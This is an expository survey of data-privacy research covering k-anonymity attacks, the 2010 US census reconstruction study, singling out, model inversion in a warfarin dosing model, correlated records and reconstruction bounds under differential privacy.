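A more serious problem with k-anonymity is that outside information can destroy its protection altogether. Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008), in *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy*, give the example of Alice, who is 28, lives in ZIP code 13012 and has visited two hospitals. Each hospital publishes a k-anonymous table. Alice's employer can narrow her down to four rows in one table and six in the other, and the only diagnosis that appears in both groups is AIDS. If the releases had been differentially private, the total privacy loss would have been at most the sum of the two hospitals' budgets.

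Ganta and colleagues also tested this attack on two sets of census records. They drew two samples from each set with 5,000 people in common and made each sample k-anonymous separately, with k = 5. The attack revealed the exact occupation of about 12% of the shared people in one set and about 60% in the other. It assumes that the attacker can find the right group for each person, which is easy with some grouping methods but not all. Larger values of k made the attack less successful. They don't call this a flaw in k-anonymity, since its designers didn't intend it for independent releases, but a publisher usually can't know what others will release.

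Sometimes an attacker doesn't even need a second table. Cohen (2022), in *Attacks on Deidentification's Defenses*, gives an example with four people and k = 2:

| Old (original) | Rich (original) | Old (published) | Rich (published) |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | * |
| no | no | no | no |
| yes | no | yes | * |
| no | no | no | no |

The publisher hides values only where it has to. If both old people had been rich, or neither had, their rows would already have matched and the publisher would have had no reason to hide anything. So exactly one of them must be rich. Anyone can now reconstruct the original four rows, though not their order, and the row for the old, rich person is unique again.

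Cohen proves that for some kinds of data, every method that coarsens values along a fixed hierarchy, and no more than necessary, is vulnerable to this sort of attack. It's less clear how much this matters for existing software, because none of the free packages Cohen lists seems to guarantee that it hides no more than necessary. Cohen also attacked a real release. The online-course provider EdX had published the records of 476,532 students with k = 5, and Cohen looked for 135 of them on LinkedIn and identified three.

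## Does differential privacy stop linkage attacks?

Differential privacy limits how much a release can add to a linkage attack, but it can't stop anybody from linking other data. Dwork and Roth's claim of "automatic neutralization" is broader. In the textbook passage that *Dealing with Linkage Attacks using Differential Privacy* quotes, they extend it to attacks that use "all past, present, and future datasets".

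Dwork and Roth argue that if Netflix had used a differentially private mechanism, the Internet Movie Database would have helped an attacker no more against a subscriber in the dataset than against someone who wasn't in it. This holds exactly only when ε = 0.

### The argument and its limits

The claim follows from two theorems. The first is that postprocessing can't weaken the guarantee. Joining a noisy table to a voter list is a computation on the table, with the voter list as part of the instructions. The attacker can choose her computation at any time, so the guarantee still holds if the list comes out ten years later, and Dwork and Roth can include future datasets.

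Some outside datasets contain the same people's private data, so joining them to the first release uses that data again. If the second dataset also came from a differentially private mechanism, the composition theorem applies and the two privacy budgets add up. The total can still become large, as it does for the hospital that answers one question a hundred times. Dwork and Roth write that overly accurate answers to too many questions will destroy privacy, and that research can only postpone this.

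Neither theorem limits the damage from a second, unprotected release. Suppose an insurer publishes exact rows without names, and two of the rows fit what an employer knows about an employee. Only one of those rows lists hepatitis, so he puts the chance that his employee has it at 50%. A hospital then makes a differentially private release with ε = 1. If the employee is in the hospital's data and the other woman is not, the release can raise his estimate to 73% at most. If both women are in the data, the two possibilities differ in two records, because the insurer's table shows that exactly one of the women has hepatitis. The limit on the change in his odds is then e², which allows 88%. The insurer's table did most of the harm, and it also loosened the limit on what the hospital's release could add.

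An attacker may also rely entirely on information that differential privacy does not protect. Newspapers reported Governor Weld's night in hospital, so adding noise to the state's insurance data would not have hidden it. Similarly, protecting another company's records would not have helped the Catholic official whom reporters identified from Grindr's location data.

*Dealing with Linkage Attacks using Differential Privacy* adds that the protection depends on the rows being drawn independently from a population. This claim is too strong, because neither the definition nor the two theorems require independence. Correlated records can still loosen the limit on an attacker's odds, as in the household example.

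### Singling out

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, covers information about identifiable people and mentions "singling out" as one way to identify somebody. Cohen and Nissim (2019), in *Towards Formalizing the GDPR's Notion of Singling Out*, turned this phrase into a mathematical test for privacy methods.

Their attacker looks at a release and writes down a description, which they call a predicate. The description isolates a record if exactly one row of the original data fits it. No mechanism can prevent this entirely. With a dataset of 365 random people, an attacker who hasn't seen any release can write "born on 15 March" and isolate somebody with probability

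365 × (1/365) × (364/365)³⁶⁴ ≈ 37%.

Cohen and Nissim therefore account for how specific the description is. Its weight w is the probability that a random member of the population fits it, which is 1/365 for the birthday. "Born on 15 March, vegan, speaks Dutch and is a concert pianist" has a far smaller weight. An attacker who isolated somebody with descriptions like this even 10% of the time would almost certainly be getting help from the release. Without a release, her chance of isolating someone in a dataset of n people is about nw when w is very small. A mechanism passes the test if no attacker can use its output to do significantly better than this baseline.

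Cohen and Nissim prove that differentially private mechanisms pass. A short argument shows by how much an attacker can beat the baseline. Suppose a hospital replaced your row with a random stranger's before running the mechanism. The release would then have nothing to do with you, so a description of weight w based on it would fit you with probability w. Putting your real row back can raise this probability to at most e^ε w + δ, by the definition of differential privacy. To isolate anybody, the description has to fit at least one of the n people, so the attacker succeeds with probability at most

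n(e^ε w + δ).

With δ = 0, this is e^ε times the baseline of nw. For a hospital with 10,000 patients and a description that fits one person in 50 million, the baseline is 0.02%. If the hospital makes a release with ε = 1, the attacker's chance is at most 0.054%.

Suppose the hospital instead publishes a k-anonymous table with k = 5 and dozens of columns. The software groups five similar patients and gives them the same coarse values, keeping as much detail as it can. These values might fit only one person in ten million in the population, yet they fit five of the 10,000 patients because the software chose them to fit those five. The attacker copies the values and adds "born in the first six days of a month", which is true of about one person in five. The combined description fits about one person in 50 million, as before, but it isolates one of the five patients with probability 5 × (1/5)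 × (4/5)⁴, or about 41%.

European data-protection authorities had advised that k-anonymity removes the risk of singling out, but were less definite about whether differential privacy does. Cohen and Nissim's result suggests that differential privacy protects against singling out better than k-anonymity does.

Passing their test is only a minimum requirement for anonymity. The attacker in the test knows nothing about the dataset except the release, while real attackers often know a great deal. An exact count also passes, but a large enough collection of exact counts fails. Cohen and Nissim construct two mechanisms that each pass alone but fail together. One publishes a secret key computed from the data, and the other publishes a person's row encrypted with that key. The bound for differential privacy also stops being useful when ε is large. For the same hospital and description at ε = 10,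 the bound is 4.4, which rules nothing out because a probability can't exceed 1.

### Rebuilding the 2010 census from its tables

The US Census Bureau tested whether attackers could link its own exact counts to named people. After the 2010 census, it considered the individual records too risky to publish in full, so it released only a 10% sample and gave no location more precise than an area of at least 100,000 people. But it also published more than 150 billion counts, many of them for single census blocks, some of which have only one resident. It protected these counts mainly by swapping the locations of some households before counting.

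*A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023) describes a two-stage attack. In the first stage, the researchers used 34 of the 180 published sets of tables to rebuild a record for each of the 308.7 million people counted. Each record listed the person's census block, sex, age, race and ethnicity (Hispanic or not).

Reconstructing a record from tables takes no mathematics when the block is very small. For one block in Yankton, South Dakota, one table shows a single resident, who is white, another shows a man aged 25 to 29, and a third shows that nobody is Hispanic. Together, the tables give a complete record of that resident, which no single table contains.

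For larger blocks, the unknowns are the numbers of people with each combination of attributes, and every published count is a sum of some of these unknowns. Solver software searches for whole numbers that satisfy all the equations, as in the clinic example but with billions of counts. Two of the tables give the exact number of men and women in each of 38 age bands, so at that level of detail only each person's race and ethnicity remain to be determined.

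In a block of 16 people in Jefferson County, Alabama, only one set of records fits the tables. Twelve residents are black and four are white, and the only man aged 67 to 69 is white. A neighbour who knew his age and address but not his race could learn it from the reconstruction. If she had gone only by the races of the other 15 residents, she would have guessed that he was black.

Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, objected that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the published tables, and that each would assign different identities to the records. Abowd and colleagues responded by using a solver to find how much two valid reconstructions of the same block could differ. With ages grouped into bands, the maximum difference was zero in 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people. Across the country,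 at most 20.1% of the records in their reconstruction could differ in even one attribute from the file behind the tables. A huge number of solutions can disagree about relatively few people, so Muralidhar's objection doesn't show that the tables prevent accurate reconstruction. The objection is stronger for exact ages, which the block tables mostly don't determine. The reconstruction matched people's original answers for 91.9% of records with ages in bands, but for only 46.6% with exact ages.

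A unique solution proves what is in the swapped file behind the tables, but that file may differ from what people answered. In blocks with fewer than ten residents, only 74% of the swapped records agree with the original answers for the same block, so a reader of the Yankton tables can't be sure that a white man in his late twenties really lived there. In blocks of 10 to 49 people, like the one in Alabama, the figure is 94%.

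### Linking the records to names

The second stage is the same kind of join that Sweeney used to identify Weld. Abowd and colleagues combined data the Bureau had bought from four companies around 2010, which listed names, addresses, sexes and birth dates. They matched these people to the reconstructed records by block, sex and age, and added the race and ethnicity in the matching record to the named person's entry. They then checked the results against the confidential census answers.

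Of 286.7 million commercial records, 166.1 million (57.9%) had a match. Of those matches, 68.5 million (41.2% of matches, 23.9% of all the commercial records) were correct about the person, including race and ethnicity. Much of the error came from the commercial data, which had the wrong block, sex or age band for most people. Even if the Census Bureau had published the original census records without names, only 49.4% of the matches would have been correct.

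They also tried a best case for the attacker, using names, blocks, sexes and ages from the census itself. This gave 267.8 million matches, and 208.5 million were correct. It is hard to imagine an attacker with such good data on the entire country, but landlords, employers and government agencies may know these facts about the people they deal with.

### How much of it was guessing?

The Bureau had released earlier versions of these results from 2019, including a best-case figure of about 180 million people, or 58% of the population. According to the blog post *shots taken shots returned regarding the census motivation for using differential privacy* (2021), John Abowd, then the Bureau's chief scientist, called the results "conclusive, indisputable, and alarming".

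The demographers Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper disagreed. They simulated a random reconstruction from national statistics and found it roughly as effective as the Bureau's attack. *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* (Francis, 2022) makes a similar case using the real 2010 data. Francis calls his method a "simple inference non-attack" because it uses only statistical inference that a census is meant to support.

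The final version of the study, which Abowd and colleagues published in the *Harvard Data Science Review* in 2025, includes two guessing methods for comparison. One assigns everyone the most common race and ethnicity in their block, and the other guesses at random in proportion to the block's racial and ethnic makeup. The "most exposed" people in the table meet three conditions: their race or ethnicity differs from the most common one in the block, nobody else in the block has the same sex and age band, and the block has only one possible reconstruction.

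| Share of matches that were right | Everyone, commercial data | Everyone, best case | Most exposed, commercial data | Most exposed, best case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 41.2% | 77.9% | 95.4% | 95.2% |
| Most common in block | 45.9% | 76.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| Random, in proportion | 39.9% | 66.3% | 20.9% | 20.2% |

The critics were right about the national figures. With commercial data, guessing the most common answer did better than the attack. People tend to live near others of the same race, so that guess is usually correct even without access to anyone's record.

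Abowd and colleagues reply that such guesses are not leaks. In Lincoln County, West Virginia, 96.7% of residents are white, so an attacker could infer that a resident is probably white whether or not she answered the census. To find leaks, they look at people whose neighbors are a misleading guide to them, such as the white man in his late sixties in the 16-person Alabama block. For the most exposed group, the reconstruction was right about 19 times in 20, while guessing was usually wrong. Most of that difference must come from those people's own census answers.

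I find this reply convincing on the main point, but the numbers need careful reading. The study's abstract gives figures of 3.4 million vulnerable people and 95% accuracy. In the attacker's best case, the attacker found a match for 2.4 million of these people and was right about 2.3 million. Swapping accounts for the missing matches, so it protected more than a quarter of this group. With commercial data, the attacker was right about 560,000 people, roughly 0.2% of the population.

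A real attacker would also be less confident than the 95% suggests. Abowd and colleagues used the confidential answers to select the exposed people, and included only commercial records that placed the person in the right block. An attacker who bought the commercial data couldn't tell which records those were. The guessing methods also ignored names. A surname can be good evidence of ethnicity, so a guesser who used it would probably do better than 20%.

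The most exposed group is narrow, but the attack also worked on 23.8 million people, some of them in that group, who lived in blocks with fewer than 100 residents and differed from their block's most common race and ethnicity. More than half of the attack's matches for them were correct, and it beat proportional guessing by at least 32 percentage points. The attack also used only a small part of the published data. Other tables describe households, and Abowd and colleagues expect, but did not test, that an attacker could use them to learn more sensitive facts, such as whether a child was adopted.

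### The 2020 census and the 2026 ban on noise

The Bureau used differential privacy for the 2020 census. To see whether this would have stopped the attack, Abowd and colleagues ran the 2020 system on the 2010 answers and attacked the result. With commercial data, the number of matches for the most exposed people fell from 587,000 to 193,000, and only 21.7% of the remaining matches were right, about the same as for proportional guessing. Swapping protected people much less. An attacker would have been right 98.2% of the time if the Bureau had swapped 5% of households, and 76.4% of the time if it had swapped half.

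This is good evidence of protection against one attack. It doesn't measure the strength of the guarantee, which depends on the privacy budget and also covers attacks that nobody has tried.

The share of records that an attacker reconstructs correctly is also a poor measure of what differential privacy achieved. *A Refreshment Stirred, Not Shaken* (2025) points out that differential privacy doesn't control this absolute success rate. Under the 2020 system, 36.6% of reconstructed records still matched somebody's real answers on all five attributes, with age grouped into bands. The figure was 8% in blocks with fewer than ten people and 76% in blocks with 1,000 or more. In a large block, many residents share the same sex, age band, race and ethnicity, so a reconstruction can contain many correct records without depending much on any one person's answers.

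The US Census Bureau can no longer use differential privacy for new statistics. In June 2026 the Department of Commerce, which oversees the Bureau, banned "noise infusion" from the Bureau's statistical products. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) explains that the ban covers differential privacy, swapping and synthetic data, but doesn't affect products already published, such as the 2020 census. The Bureau must now rely on coarsening, such as wider age ranges, and on withholding figures as a last resort. It says the ban responds to concerns that noise had made the statistics less accurate and less trustworthy.

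Johnson and Bowen, in *Commerce's Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis*, object that the order moves back towards the standards of the 1980 census, which the Bureau had called insufficient. Abowd and colleagues had tried a version of the 1980 rules on the 2010 data and found that it would have withheld up to 87.7% of the block-level tables that states need to redraw voting districts, while still giving no provable defence against reconstruction.

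Coarsening can make reconstruction harder because it leaves the attacker with fewer equations and less detail to recover. But the remaining counts are exact, so the risk depends on how many the Bureau publishes. In the 2010 study, adding two sets of tables to the first 32 raised the number of people with a unique reconstruction from 83 million to 97 million. The Bureau plans to release a trial product for the 2030 census in mid-2027.

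## When is a correct guess about someone a leak from the data?

In the 2010 census attack, guessing the most common race and ethnicity in each block was right more often than matching commercial data to the reconstructed records. A correct guess about someone is therefore weak evidence that their data leaked. To judge whether it did, we need to know how accurate the guess would have been without a leak, and researchers disagree about how to define that baseline.

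In 1977, the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that nobody should be able to learn anything about an individual from a statistical database that they couldn't have learned without access to it. No useful release can meet this standard, under which every correct guess that depends on a release is a leak.

### Why useful statistics always reveal something

Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, explain the problem with an example about height. Suppose people consider their exact height private, and a database publishes the average height of women of each nationality. An attacker has heard that the radio presenter Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. This tells him little on its own, but with the published average he can work out her height, whether or not she is in the database.

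Adding noise to the average doesn't protect Terry Gross. Suppose the database holds 10,000 Lithuanian women and the curator clips heights to between 120 and 220 cm. Replacing one woman changes the average by at most 0.01 cm, so at ε = 1 the Laplace noise has a standard deviation of about 0.14 mm. The attacker still learns Gross's height almost exactly, even though every woman in the database gets the full privacy guarantee.

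Dwork and Naor prove that a damaging hint of this kind exists for any useful release. For a secret with only two possible values, the hint could be "Terry Gross has diabetes if the published number of flu patients is even, and doesn't if it is odd." If nobody can predict whether the number will be even, the hint is useless by itself, but anyone who also has the release can work out whether she has diabetes.

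The same trick works for a longer secret y, written as a string of ℓ bits. Whoever writes the hint uses the unpredictable part of the published results to compute a string r of ℓ random-looking bits. The hint is y with its bits flipped wherever r has a 1. Anyone who has the published results can compute r, flip the same bits back and read y. This is a one-time pad whose key is computed from the published results. If the results are noisy, the hint also needs some error-correcting information, so that everyone who sees roughly the right numbers computes the same key.

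Dwork and Naor compare an attacker who has the hint and the release with one who has only the hint. If the release reveals all the useful facts exactly, the difference between their chances of success is at least

1 − (γ + μ + τ + 2^(−ℓ)),

where γ is the chance that the data contain no secret of length ℓ, μ is the best chance of finding a secret from the release without a hint, and τ is a small error from computing the key. If γ and μ are both 1%, τ is negligible and the secret has 20 bits, the release raises the chance of success by at least 98 percentage points.

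Dwork and Naor admit that this attacker is "arguably contrived", because somebody who already knows the secret has to hand out a coded version of it. So the theorem doesn't show how often such hints occur, but it does rule out a privacy promise that covers all outside knowledge. Encryption avoids this problem because only the intended recipient has the key, whereas the attacker and the honest reader of a statistical release get the same numbers.

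Ordinary research can reveal things about people without any contrived hint. For example, an insurer can apply a study of smokers to a smoker it knows about. Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues use a similar example in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (2021), a 40-year-old smoker called Mr. S, and add that scientists had linked smoking to cancer before he was born.

In a study of the 2020 census, Kenny and colleagues predicted the race of about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina from their names and addresses. The predictions were about as accurate with differentially private census data as with the 2010 data, which they took as a sign that the new system might not protect everyone. Bun and colleagues reply that such predictions describe the relationship between surnames, places and ethnicity. The prediction for a voter can change when she moves across the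 country, even though her ethnicity stays the same.

This reply is convincing for large areas, but a statistic about a group can still expose a person, as the one-person block in Yankton showed. To test for a leak, we can ask whether the guess would change if that person's record were different or missing.

Some researchers are less willing to set aside what an attacker learns from other people's records. Han and Wang's *Sensitive Disclosures under Differential Privacy Guarantees* points out that differential privacy assumes such learning isn't a violation, and investigates how much private information it can disclose. If an insurer charges Mr. S more because of the smoking study, he is harmed, but he couldn't have avoided that by staying out of the study, and the curator couldn't have prevented it without hiding the study's main result.

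### The warfarin study

The drug warfarin prevents blood clots. The right dose can differ tenfold between patients. Too little may lead to a stroke and too much to uncontrolled bleeding. Variants of two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9, account for part of the difference, so researchers have published models that predict a patient's dose from these genes and from facts such as age, height, weight and race.

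Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014), in *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, used a model that predicts warfarin dose to infer patients' genotypes, an attack they call model inversion. They trained a linear regression on 2,644 patients and kept another 853 for testing. Their attacker has the model and knows the target's demographic details and stable warfarin dose, but not the target's genes. She enters each possible genotype into the model to get a predicted dose. A genotype scores well if it is common and the predicted dose is close to the real one. She picks the genotype with the highest score.

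VKORC1 has three possible combinations of variants. The results for this gene, with rounded estimates in the second and fourth rows, were:

| Method of guessing | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| Always choose the most common combination | 36% |
| Attack on patients outside the training data | about 55% |
| Attack on patients in the training data | 58% |
| Regression trained directly to predict the gene | about 63% |

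For CYP2C9, neither the attack nor the directly trained regression was more accurate than always guessing the most common combination, which was right 75% of the time.

About 19 of the 22 points in the rise from 36% to 58% come from a medical fact, the link between this gene and the dose, which applies to anyone who takes warfarin. The attack therefore worked almost as well on patients whose records the model had never used. Fredrikson and colleagues present the rise as a risk to patients' genetic privacy, but only the remaining 3 points, roughly 80 extra correct guesses among the 2,644 patients, are evidence of a leak from the training records. This leak is small but probably real, since the training patients were still easier to guess on average when Fredrikson and colleagues repeated the split 100 times.

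Francis (2025), in *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures*, argues that Fredrikson and colleagues drew the wrong conclusion because they used the 36% baseline and didn't recognise that the held-out patients provided a better one. This is a little unfair, because they did report the 3-point difference and described it as a leak about the training patients specifically. But their headline figure is the 22 points.

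Other researchers have questioned whether model inversion is a privacy breach. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016) notes that model inversion neither produces a training record nor shows whether a given record was in the training data. Shmatikov (2017), in lecture slides that cover the warfarin attack, asks whether inference breaches privacy and recommends a post by Frank McSherry ironically titled *Statistical inference considered harmful*.

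Whether a correct guess counts as a leak may have legal consequences. In *Algorithms that remember*, Veale, Binns and Edwards argue that inversion and membership attacks could lead the law to classify some models as personal data. The warfarin result is a weak reason to do this, at least for the sake of patients in the training data, because the model reveals most of the same information about people outside it.

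Fredrikson and colleagues then trained differentially private versions of the regression. At ε = 1 or below, the attack was no more accurate on training patients than on others, as one would hope. At ε = 1, it also beat the 36% baseline by only about 5 points. This drop was a side effect of adding enough noise to damage the medical pattern itself, which differential privacy doesn't promise to hide.

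In simulated clinical trials, the private models with ε of 5 or less raised the risk of death or other bad outcomes by up to 26% compared with giving everyone the same starting dose. Fredrikson and colleagues found no ε that both protected the gene and kept the model useful. However, their test of protection required hiding the link between gene and dose, which a dosing model needs. With many more patients, the same ε would damage the model less, and strangers' genes would become easier to guess again.

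### Choosing the comparison

The choice of baseline can make a harmless guess look like an attack. In Francis's example, someone uses a dataset of professions to guess the sex of construction workers. If 98% of construction workers are men, always guessing "male" is right 98% of the time. This is no better than a sensible guess about any construction worker, but it looks like a serious leak when the baseline is a coin toss.

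Domingo-Ferrer (2025), in *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?*, uses a traditional statistical definition under which "attribute disclosure" occurs when an attacker can determine a confidential value very precisely after seeing the release. This definition has no baseline, so an accurate guess from a population pattern would count. He also argues that most attacks on trained models are weaker in practice than the literature suggests, partly because an attacker often can't be certain. For example, several people may share the known attributes but have different incomes. This argument seems to err in the other direction by discounting uncertain guesses too heavily, since an employer or insurer may act on a guess that is only 90% certain.

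Bargav Jayaraman and David Evans used a more demanding baseline in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (2022). Imputation is a standard way to fill in missing values in a table by learning from complete records how the attributes are related. They compared attacks on trained models with imputation by somebody who had similar population data but no access to the model. Many of the attacks did no better than imputation, but attackers who could inspect the inside of the model identified some sensitive values that imputation missed.

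Yeom and colleagues, in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017), instead compare the same attack on two groups of people. Let k be the attributes the attacker knows about a target, s the sensitive attribute, and A(model, k) her guess. The attribute advantage is

Pr[A(model, k) = s | target in the training data] − Pr[A(model, k) = s | target not in the training data].

Both groups must come from the same population, because otherwise one group may simply be easier to guess. In the warfarin study, the advantage for VKORC1 was about 0.03.

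Overfitting, where a model performs better on its training data than on new data, can give an attack a positive advantage. If the warfarin model predicts the doses of its training patients unusually well, the true genotype will give the best match to the actual dose more often for them than for other patients.

Differential privacy limits this advantage. Suppose an attack is wrong about people outside the training data with probability 45%. If δ = 0, adding a person's record to the training data can reduce the probability of an error about that person by at most a factor of e^ε. At ε = 1 the error probability stays above 16%, so the attack can be right about people in the training data at most 83% of the time, compared with 55% for people outside it. At ε = 0.1 the limit is 59%.

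These limits allow leaks much larger than the one in the warfarin regression. Fredrikson and colleagues also built differentially private histograms, which they used to generate tables of artificial patients. They scored the attack on VKORC1 with a measure that balances common and rare genotypes. The gap in score between training and held-out patients was 3.9 to 5.9 points for the private histograms, but at most 3.7 for the regression with no noise. A histogram contains much more detail than the regression's short list of coefficients, so a release with a privacy guarantee can leak more than a simpler one without it. Later tests of synthetic data use the same held-out comparison.

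### Attacks that succeed on a few people

An average over all targets can hide a serious leak about some of them. Suppose an attacker wants to know which of 1,000 people carry a gene variant that half the population has. She learns the answer for 20 people from the release and tosses a coin for the other 980. On average, she will be correct for 510 people, or 51%, which is only one percentage point better than guessing. But if she can tell which 20 answers are reliable, she can make claims about only those people and always be correct.

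Francis therefore wants researchers to measure both precision, the share of the attacker's guesses that are right, and recall, the share of targets for whom she makes a guess. In this example, the attacker can choose between 51% precision with full recall and 100% precision with 2% recall. Published attacks often resemble the second option. Narayanan and Shmatikov's search with IMDb ratings and Cohen's search on LinkedIn, for example, each produced only two or three confident matches.

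To measure this, Francis gives each guess a confidence score and calculates precision at several cut-offs. The attacker must be able to compute the score from what she sees, so this is a fairer test than the census study's 95% figure for the most exposed people, whom Abowd and colleagues selected using confidential answers.

Francis also changes the baseline. For each target, the tester removes that person's record from the original data and trains the best available predictor on everyone else's exact records, while the attacker sees only the anonymised release. The tester then compares the predictor and the attacker using a single score that combines precision and recall, even when they guess about different numbers of people.

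Francis tested the method with an attack that looks for the closest matching row in moderately anonymised data. The method classed more than 25% of the attacks as risky even though the older comparison of average accuracy had classed them as safe. A stronger baseline should make attacks look less risky, so the increase probably comes from counting recall.

The baseline represents the most that anyone could infer about a person from other people's data. It assumes exact records for everyone else, which no real attacker has, and Francis doesn't claim otherwise. A real attacker may still learn a lot from an attack that doesn't beat the baseline, but nothing that depends on the target's own record. Such an attack is less clearly harmless when the other people are the target's relatives.

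### Relatives and other correlated records

Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala raised this objection in *No Free Lunch in Data Privacy* (2011), arguing that removing someone's record may leave evidence about them in other people's records. For example, a member of a social network may introduce friends who then connect with one another, and deleting the member's own links leaves those connections in place. The same problem arises with the infected household of ten, where someone who looks only at ε for a single record will underestimate what an attacker can learn about the household's members.

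Liu, Chakraborty and Mittal (2016), in *Dependence Makes You Vulnerable*, put the objection more strongly, writing that differential privacy assumes independent records. They attacked differentially private answers computed from the data of Gowalla, a location-sharing service, and used friendships between users to infer where somebody had been. They proposed adding more noise when records are more closely related. The curator has to know how strong these relationships are, and the guarantee can fail if she underestimates them.

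McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, objected in the comments on the team's blog post, *Differential Privacy is Vulnerable to Correlated Data*. He wrote that the guarantee still holds when records are correlated. Under it, nothing bad will happen to you as a result of contributing your data. It conceals the data that come from you, but not all data about you, because other people may supply some of it. Prateek Mittal replied that this leaves out the most common situation in social, communication and genetic data. He wrote that removing his own genome from a database may not keep it secret if a close relative's is still there. McSherry agreed, but asked whether anyone has the right to suppress a relative's contribution to protect their own secret.

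An example shows what each of them has in mind. A woman takes part in a genetic study and her son doesn't. An attacker thinks there is a 10% chance that she carries a rare mutation. A carrier has a 50% chance of passing it on, and the attacker knows that the father doesn't carry it, so his estimate for the son is 5%. If the study publishes a noisy count with ε = 1 and no other relative took part, his estimate for the mother can rise to 23% at most, and his estimate for the son to about 12%. The son's own data had no effect, as McSherry would point out, yet the attacker has learned something about him. The limit on what the attacker can learn from the mother's record also limits what he can learn about the son. That limit would be much looser if ten relatives had taken part.

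McSherry is right about the theorem, but Mittal has a good point about how people use it, since a patient who hears that a database is "private" may well assume that nobody can learn her secrets from it.

Part of the apparent leakage in this debate again comes from the choice of baseline. Changchang Liu wrote in the same discussion that an attacker who knows how records are related gains information even at ε = 0. At ε = 0 the output doesn't depend on the data, so the gain can only come from the attacker's outside knowledge. A measure that includes this gain mixes what the release added with what the attacker could have inferred without the release.

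A curator who wants to protect whole families can make the family the privacy unit. To give a family of ten a combined guarantee of ε = 1, she can set ε = 0.1 for each person, which makes the Laplace noise in a count ten times as large. In a big dataset, the count is still useful with that much noise. The same approach wouldn't work for a group as large as all smokers, because the noise needed to hide what they have in common would also hide the effect of smoking.

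## How much do known attributes help an attacker recover the rest of one record?

Known attributes help an attacker guess the rest of a record before she sees a release, and they can also make the release more useful to her. When δ = 0, a short formula covers both effects.

### An attacker who knows every other record

*Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (Balle, Cherubin and Hayes, 2022) studies an attacker, called the informed adversary, who knows the training algorithm, the trained model and every training record except the target's. The attacker may also have side knowledge about the target, such as some of the missing record's attributes.

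Real attackers rarely know this much, and Balle and colleagues describe such an attacker as unrealistic. They use her because a defence that works against her should also work against attackers who know less. This reasoning holds only if the records are unrelated to each other, so it fails for the infected household of ten.

The informed adversary's prior is a probability distribution over possible records that represents her uncertainty about the target. Known attributes narrow the prior. If she knows that the target is 52, for example, she can rule out every record with a different age.

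Balle and colleagues then define reconstruction robustness. A mechanism is robust for a given prior if no attack can get within a chosen error of the true record with more than a chosen probability. Users of the definition must decide which errors matter. If the record is a photograph of a car, a reconstruction with a legible number plate may be a serious leak even if the background is wrong.

The baseline p is the probability that the attacker's best guess succeeds without the release. If she knows some of the target's attributes, p must be calculated given those attributes.

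### The limit when δ = 0

Suppose each of a hospital's records contains one of 100 equally common diagnoses. An attacker who knows nothing about the target can guess the diagnosis correctly with probability p = 1%. If the target's age and postcode narrow the diagnosis to four equally likely options, an attacker who knows both has p = 25%.

She now sees a release and picks the diagnosis that seems most likely. Let q be the probability that she gave this diagnosis beforehand, which can't be more than p. Because she knows every other record, the release can multiply the odds that her guess is right by at most e^ε, from q/(1 − q) to e^ε · q/(1 − q). Turning the odds back into a probability, and replacing q with the larger p, gives

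success ≤ e^ε p / (1 − p + e^ε p) = e^ε / (e^ε − 1 + 1/p).

This holds for every possible output, so it also holds on average. The same argument works for approximate guesses if p is the chance that a blind guess is close enough.

| What the attacker has to guess | Baseline p | Limit at ε = 1 | Limit at ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of 100 diagnoses | 1% | 2.7% | 99.6% |
| One of 4 diagnoses, if she knows age and postcode | 25% | 47.5% | 99.99% |
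| A nine-digit number | 1 in a billion | 1 in 370 million | 1 in 45,000 |
| Its last four digits, if she knows the first five | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 3,700 | 69% |

At ε = 1, knowing the age and postcode raises the limit on the attacker's chance of guessing the diagnosis by about 45 percentage points. The better baseline accounts for 24 of them. The other 21 arise because the release can now add up to 22.5 points to her chances, compared with 1.7 before. The most a release can add at this ε is about 24.5 points, when the baseline is 38%. Above that, the possible gain shrinks as the baseline approaches certainty.

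The two kinds of help are easier to compare as odds. The age and postcode changed her odds from 1 to 99 to 1 to 3, which is a factor of 33. A release would need an ε of at least 3.5 to do the same. So two facts that a neighbour might know can help an attacker more than any release with ε = 1.

At ε = 10, the formula guarantees almost no protection for the diagnosis, even against an attacker who knows no attributes. It still protects the nine-digit number because there are so many possible values. *Analyzing Privacy Leakage in Machine Learning via Multiple Hypothesis Testing* (Guo, Sablayrolles and Sanjabi, 2023) concludes more generally that the ε a designer can tolerate grows with the logarithm of the number of possible values. Balle and colleagues prove a similar result for records with many numerical attributes. But a designer who chooses a large ε for this reason is relying on the attacker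 not already knowing part of the value. If the attacker knows five of the nine digits, the limit on their chance of recovering the full number rises from 1 in 45,000 to 69%.

Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle, in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*, describe the prior as a shortlist of candidate records that the attacker has narrowed down using side knowledge. With only two candidates left, reconstruction means telling two neighbouring datasets apart, as in the definition of differential privacy. Balle and colleagues prove that protection against such well-informed attackers requires differential privacy. Suppose an attacker has narrowed the target down to two records and favours one of them by e^ε to 1. If a release never makes her more accurate, for any two records and whichever one she favours, the mechanism must be differentially private with that ε and δ = 0.

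Their own limit on the attacker's success is the simpler expression e^ε p. For small p it gives almost the same value as the formula above, but at ε = 1 and p = 25% the limit is 68% instead of 47.5%. They also cite an earlier result for finite sets of candidates, which is identical to the formula above when all candidates are equally likely.

### Trade-off curves

The formula doesn't cover Gaussian noise, which needs a δ above zero. DP-SGD uses Gaussian noise, and so did the 2020 census. A single pair of ε and δ is a poor description of the privacy this noise provides, so researchers often use a curve instead.

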